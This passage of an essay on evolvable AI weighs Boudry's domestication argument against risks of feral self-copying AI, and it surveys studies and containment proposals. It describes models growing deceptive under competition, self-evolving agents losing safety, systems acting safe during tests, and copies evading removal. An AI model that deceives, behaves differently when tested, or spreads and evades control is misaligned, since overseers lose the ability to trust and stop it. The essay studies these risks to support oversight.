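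The two sides also disagree about how intelligence affects control. Boudry points out that decades of selecting chess programs for skill haven't made them harder to control, and argues that greater ability doesn't automatically bring a desire for dominance. But a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent that writes code and uses networks has skills that would also help it spread. The chess example shows that greater skill doesn't have to reduce control, but it is weak evidence about skills that can be used against the controls themselves. Systems can also evolve to spread without a desire for dominance, as viruses do.

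Boudry attributes apparent deception in language models mainly to their tendency to continue whatever story the prompt suggests. He adds that companies retrain models that deceive, so deception reduces a model's chances of being developed further. This pressure favours honesty, but it applies only to deception that someone detects, so less obvious cases may remain.

### Would a feral AI win?

Boudry expects some AI systems to eventually reproduce in the wild, through an accident or because someone releases them deliberately, but he doesn't expect this to end the world. Computer viruses, some of which change their own code to avoid detection, have competed with antivirus software for decades without a lasting victory for either side. He also notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, and expects obedient AI systems to help hunt down feral ones.

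These comparisons support the idea that defenders can adapt, but they don't guarantee that defenders will succeed. In Tierra, hyper-parasites did drive the parasites to extinction. But people write ordinary computer viruses, which can't plan new attacks as a capable language model might. Boudry also mentions that early humans wiped out several large animal species, though he thinks a feral AI would face more capable opponents. The outcome depends on whether the defenders improve as quickly as the system they are trying to remove.

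In PNAS, Boudry objected to the original paper's warning of a "Wuhan moment" because the coronavirus behind the pandemic came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for a very long time, while AI has always been under human selection. Müller and colleagues reply that they drew the comparison because people knew before the pandemic how new diseases could pass from animals to humans and could have regulated those routes more strictly. They accept that evolvable AI may still be at an early stage.

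They also invoke the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They conclude that when experts consider the collapse of society possible, the only acceptable policy is to prepare for the worst outcome. That goes further than the principle, which still allows policymakers to consider what a measure costs and how well it works. Still, the case for inexpensive limits on self-copying AI doesn't depend on knowing how soon the danger will arrive, and Boudry supports such limits too.

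### When models compete for an audience

Boudry's comparison with domestication assumes that companies and customers reward helpful, honest behaviour. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) instead optimised language models to win an audience's approval in three simulated settings: selling products, winning elections and attracting engagement on social media. They compared the models' gains in success with changes in harmful behaviour.

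| | Gain in success | Accompanying increase in harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% in sales | 14.0% in deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% in vote share | 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% in engagement | 188.6% in disinformation and 16.3% in promotion of harmful behaviour |

Disinformation on social media increased by far the most, by 188.6%, but how common it became depends on how common it was before. Its share of posts could have risen from 1% to 2.9%, or from 20% to 58%. The other increases are more modest. If 10% of marketing messages were deceptive before, a 14.0% rise would bring that to 11.4%.

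The harmful behaviour increased even when the instructions explicitly told the models to stay truthful. This complicates part of Boudry's reply. He says that when people select AI systems for engagement, the harm comes from human intentions such as profit, as it does with addictive cigarettes. In these simulations the goal was to win customers, votes or attention, but deception grew as a by-product of competing for approval, against the instructions.

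The result fits the 5% example, where a trait spreads because it accompanies success and nobody removes it. But the experiment only partly tests the natural-selection argument, because El and Zou trained the models towards a goal and could stop at any time, and no model controlled its own copying. The audiences were also simulated, and real customers might punish lies that simulated customers miss, or believe lies that simulated customers would catch. The experiment shows that competition can weaken honesty, but it doesn't show that competition produces systems nobody can switch off.

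### Agents that change as they learn

AI agents can also become less safe when they have no rivals. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that improve themselves through experience. They call changes that lead to unintended or harmful results "misevolution". Some agents became less safe as they accumulated memories of earlier work. Others introduced security weaknesses when they made new tools or reused existing ones. The problems were widespread and affected even agents built on leading models of the time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

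An agent's memories and tools can change its behaviour while the underlying model stays the same. Suppose an agent writes a program to download and open files, uses it safely on files from its own company, and saves it because it worked. Months later, it uses the program on a file from a stranger, and nothing checks the file for malicious code. No one selected for carelessness, but the agent kept a tool that succeeded at one task and later used it where it was dangerous.

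"Evolution" here means that an agent changes over time, and doesn't require a population of agents or unauthorised copying. The finding still matters for the debate about domestication. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay pointed out that feral dogs remain much friendlier to people than wolves are, because they inherit traits that breeders selected. AI systems bred for docility might similarly stay docile for some time after escaping human control. Shao and colleagues' work gives reason to doubt this, because some of their agents lost part of the effect of their safety training while still under human supervision.

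Shao and colleagues show that agents can acquire unsafe behaviour, which is one way inherited differences could arise. If developers copied an agent along with its memories and tools, the new agent would start with any unsafe habits the old one had picked up. Competition could then spread those habits if they made the agent more successful. Whether selection would favour them depends on how developers choose which agents to copy.

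### Creativity makes control harder

The central question in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) is whether people can control the creativity of open-ended search in a productive and predictable way. The paper mentions searches that might design new neural networks, new learning algorithms or, most ambitiously, general artificial intelligence. Restrictions tight enough to keep out harmful designs that nobody anticipated could also rule out the discoveries that make the search worthwhile.

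*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) argues that open-ended AI trades control for creativity. Most AI alignment work assumes that a system pursues an explicit goal set by people, who can then ask whether the goal is right and whether the system follows it. An open-ended system has no single fixed goal, and its aims and behaviour may change over time. Its behaviour also arises from interactions among agents, models, tools and changing environments, so checking each part separately may not be enough. Guidance that worked at first may stop working, so people have to keep updating it.

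Under the definition from Hughes and colleagues, an open-ended system will eventually surprise any observer who stops learning, and a safety test that nobody updates is in the same position. The definition also requires the system to be learnable, so oversight could work in principle if the people and tools doing it learn quickly enough. The definition doesn't set that speed, and a system that produces thousands of variants a day could outpace any human reviewer.

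Creativity and control conflict less in many current searches. AlphaEvolve's users choose the score it optimises and can inspect the final program before using it. The argument applies more strongly to searches that invent their own tasks, change their own evaluators or run for long periods without review. The Red Queen Gödel Machine changes its evaluators, but people still set the schedule for replacing them and choose the human decisions used to judge reviewers.

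### How to contain an evolving system

Core War and Tierra show the safest approach, because their programs can run only on an artificial machine. But this confines only the evolving programs. In Digital Red Queen, the language model that writes them runs outside the artificial machine and could write ordinary code if someone asked it to. Artificial machines are also useless for many practical purposes. An agent that repairs real software, for example, needs to read files, run commands and often use a network.

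Researchers therefore put more capable agents in sandboxes, but a sandbox has to allow whatever the task requires, and each permission is a possible way out. People also deliberately take successful programs out of sandboxes to use them. The NESS's *Evolving AI* (2026), a commentary on the PNAS paper, asks whether a deceptive system could seem safe during testing and cause harm after its release. Ofria's organisms showed a simple form of this problem when they evolved to stop copying themselves during his tests, although they had no plan to deceive him.

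If developers find a dangerous change in one variant, a complete record of descent shows which others inherited it. The PNAS paper proposes treating model variants as genetic material and, as The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* reports, reviewing the origin of adapters and merges. An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes a model's behaviour, and a merge combines the weights of several models. Such records work well inside a laboratory, where the search creates every variant. They don't prevent harmful changes, and they can't include copies that someone makes in secret.

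Limits on copying act more directly on evolution. Proposals include requiring human approval before an agent can deploy itself or run on its own servers, as well as licences, audits and routine tests that put deceptive agents at a disadvantage. For evolving robots, *Robot Evolution* proposes one central site for reproduction, with a kill switch. This restriction would be easier to enforce on robots, which need parts and a place to be assembled, than on software, which anyone with a suitable computer can copy.

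According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, control over reproduction must be complete, because imperfect control selects most strongly for traits that evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. A worked example supports the warning about selection, but not the claim that control must be complete. Suppose that 100 million AI copies are loose on a network, and 10,000 of them are better at evading removal. Each copy tries to make five new ones and then stops running. Defenders block 99% of attempts by ordinary copies and 90% of attempts by evaders.

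| | Ordinary copies | Better evaders |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 99,990,000 | 10,000 |
| Successful new copies from each one | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| After four generations | about 625 | 625 |

The evaders rise from one in 10,000 to half the population in four generations, far faster than the trait with a 5% advantage. But they too leave fewer than one successor on average, so both groups shrink and would eventually disappear. The risk is that a more successful variant could appear before then. If defenders block only 75% of its attempts, it leaves 1.25 successors on average, and its numbers can grow. Control therefore requires keeping every variant that arises below one successor on average, but not stopping every copy. This is much easier when there are few copies and people respond early.

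Such limits also need a clear threshold. A regulator can't tell from terms like "breeding" or "ecosystem" when to require approval, especially for open models that many people change and share. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose an "evolvability risk assessment" of both the model and the whole system around it. A practical version could measure how many copies an agent can make without a person's approval, which changes those copies inherit and how quickly people can find and stop them.
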